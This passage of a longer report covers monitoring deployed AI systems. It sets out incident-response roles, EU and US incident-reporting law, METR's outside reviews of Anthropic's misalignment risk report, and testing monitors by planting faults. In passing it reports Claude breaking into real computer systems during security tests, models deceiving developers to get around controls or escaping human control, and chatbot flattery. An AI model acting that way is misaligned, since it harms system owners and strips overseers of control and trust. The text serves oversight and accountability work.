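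These comments are good evidence that practitioners run into such problems, but not of how often they do. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and they counted comments rather than companies. They also didn't test any remedies.

### A division of roles

Rao and colleagues report that there is still no agreement on who is responsible for monitoring and for fixing incidents. The division of responsibility suggested here is therefore a proposal based on past failures, and no trial has shown that it works.

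| Role at the shop | Duty | What this person may do without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm owner, one per alarm, with a deputy | Acknowledge the alarm within an hour, check the slices and record a decision | Dismiss an anomaly, with a reason and an expiry date |
| Person on duty | Limit the harm | Roll back, switch off a feature or pass refunds to a person |
| Reviewer from outside the release team | Read the week's dismissals and the evidence behind them | Reopen an anomaly or hold a release |
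| Contact for outsiders | Reply to customers, researchers and the model's provider | Open an anomaly |

One person should be able to stop the assistant, but restarting it should require both the person on duty and the reviewer to agree. In this example, rolling back after every alarm from the shop's two control charts would cost about $900 a year in false alarms, while waiting three days for approval during a single real fault would cost $3,600. Letting one person stop the assistant works only if managers don't punish people for unnecessary rollbacks, because otherwise the person on duty will still ask for permission first.

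The reviewer needs access to the conversations and test results, not only the alarm owner's summary. Otherwise the review may confirm the first judgement, as NASA's reviews did before Challenger. If the reviewer and the alarm owner disagree, the anomaly should stay open until a named director decides, with a deadline of perhaps two days. The director should record the reasons, because the same anomaly may come back.

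Customers need an easy way to report an answer, such as a button that saves the conversation with the time, software version and settings. Researchers need an address for reports and a promised reply time. Some workshop attendees didn't know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw, so the shop should accept both at the same address. It should use these reports to find faults, not to measure how common they are. One attendee warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

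The shop can't roll back a model that belongs to its provider. The shop's contract with the provider should therefore name a contact for reporting anomalies, set a notice period for changes and state how long the old snapshot will remain available. If the provider doesn't reply, the person on duty can still switch to another model or have staff answer the customers.

Two people can fill all these roles in a small business. The person who made a change should not make the final decision on whether the change caused an anomaly.

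### What the law requires

The shop's refund assistant probably falls outside all the rules in this table, which cover high-risk uses, medical devices and the most powerful models.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires or permits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | Systems that keep learning after sale must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs |
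| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The same dates | A provider with reason to think a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | August 2, 2026, on paper | Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, under a written plan |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2, 2026, on paper | Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths (10 days) and serious disruption of critical infrastructure (2 days) |
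| US law on changes to medical devices | December 2022 | Manufacturers may make changes covered by an approved plan without a new application |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

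The later European dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The December 2027 date covers stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, while the August 2028 date covers AI inside products such as medical devices. The amendment didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and those articles apply only to high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably bind few providers, if any, before December 2027.

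Suppose a bank buys a model that decides who gets a loan. The model learns from repayments, but people it rejects never get the chance to repay, so its mistakes about them don't appear in the data. Article 15 would require the provider to deal with this feedback loop if the model keeps learning while in use. It is less clear whether the article applies if engineers retrain the model by hand twice a year and release each result as a new version.

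Article 72 would require the provider to monitor the model's performance, but it doesn't specify how small a change the monitoring must detect or how quickly. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. The original Act set a February 2026 deadline for a binding template.

Article 20 requires the provider to correct the model if the provider has reason to think it has become too inaccurate to meet the Act's requirements. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is harder to apply to slow drift. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination could count, but if the model becomes a little worse at judging applicants every month, there may never be an event to report.

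Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The provider can still act quickly if it keeps an unaltered copy of the faulty version, as the shop would before a rollback.

A bigger gap is that the amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Drift caused by new inputs or users involves no change in design, so a loan model sold to private banks in November 2027 could get steadily worse without coming under these rules. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.

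Enforcement may also be slow. When one company makes both the model and the product built on it, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the product and receives its incident reports. If a national authority suspects a violation, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. But it can order the company to keep data and documents that an investigation might need.

For medical devices, US law instead lets the Food and Drug Administration approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. The agency asks that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within the plan's limits. The standard each update is compared against matters, because a series of permitted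 updates can lead to the bio-creep that Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated.

Such a plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes to the device, but not a fall in accuracy that occurs because a hospital has begun to treat older patients. Separate rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, generally within 30 days. But if a model misses slightly more cancers each month, staff may not recognise that it is malfunctioning.

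The New York law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They must report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, that leads to death or injury. California's definition is similar but also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Drift towards that kind of deception could be reportable in California before anyone is hurt. ChatGPT's flattery and goblins, and Claude's misrouted requests, would not clearly have qualified under either law.

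Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines in New York of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is still hiring staff to run the system. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported in September that the responsible office had just hired its first full-time employee. The attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

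Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a business that rents a model may never learn that the model's developer has reported an incident. California also requires a channel for the public to report incidents. Neither law requires a developer to prove that its correction worked. The US vehicle regulator can ask whether a correction worked, and is now asking this about Waymo's school bus update.

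### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Outside reviewers can examine a company's monitoring even where no law requires it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published such a review on October 20, 2026. It examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those with aims their developers didn't intend) was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment the company already knows about.

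In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the risk will rise as models become more capable unless the safeguards improve too.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Finding no change with a probe set of unknown resolution means little for the same reason. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

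Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

METR has since had more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An earlier METR review (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

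### Benefits and costs of outside review

Preparing material for outside reviewers can reveal faults before they read it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some relevant ones. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's review, and the transcripts contained a fourth incident.

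Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter selected 9.2 million (2%) for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious. The fourth incident had happened in January, so it might have gone unnoticed for longer without METR's request.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, arguing that it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. The last point seems the most serious, because a reviewer who finds a dangerous fault can't order the company to stop. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which would help them find faults but wouldn't let them order a stop.

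Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic problem is the lack of a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, which leaves little that an auditor can simply verify. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that more people can judge it. The examples withheld from METR's public version support her view, since its readers had a more favourable picture than the reviewers did.

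Some secrecy is still reasonable, because detailed descriptions of a monitor's weaknesses could help people evade it and transcripts can contain customers' private information. Privacy rules limited what even Anthropic's own engineers could read during the 2025 faults, and outside review would give more people access. Reviewers can avoid much of the privacy problem by starting with test transcripts, which usually involve no customers.

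A right to veto a review is harder to justify, even if the company never uses it. If Anthropic had blocked METR's October review, the public might not have known it existed. The terms of the November review were better. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any findings depended on it.

Outside review is also slow. The October review appeared more than three months after the mid-July date it assessed, so such reviews can't replace alarms or the people who respond to them. They are better suited to checking whether the alarms work.

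Reviewers could test a company's monitors directly by planting known faults in its test logs and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch all 30 planted faults, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10% of faults of that kind. The test uses no customer data, and the company can publish the result without describing the faults. The result is weak evidence of how well the monitors catch other kinds of fault, so reviewers should choose the planted faults without the company's help and use new ones each time.
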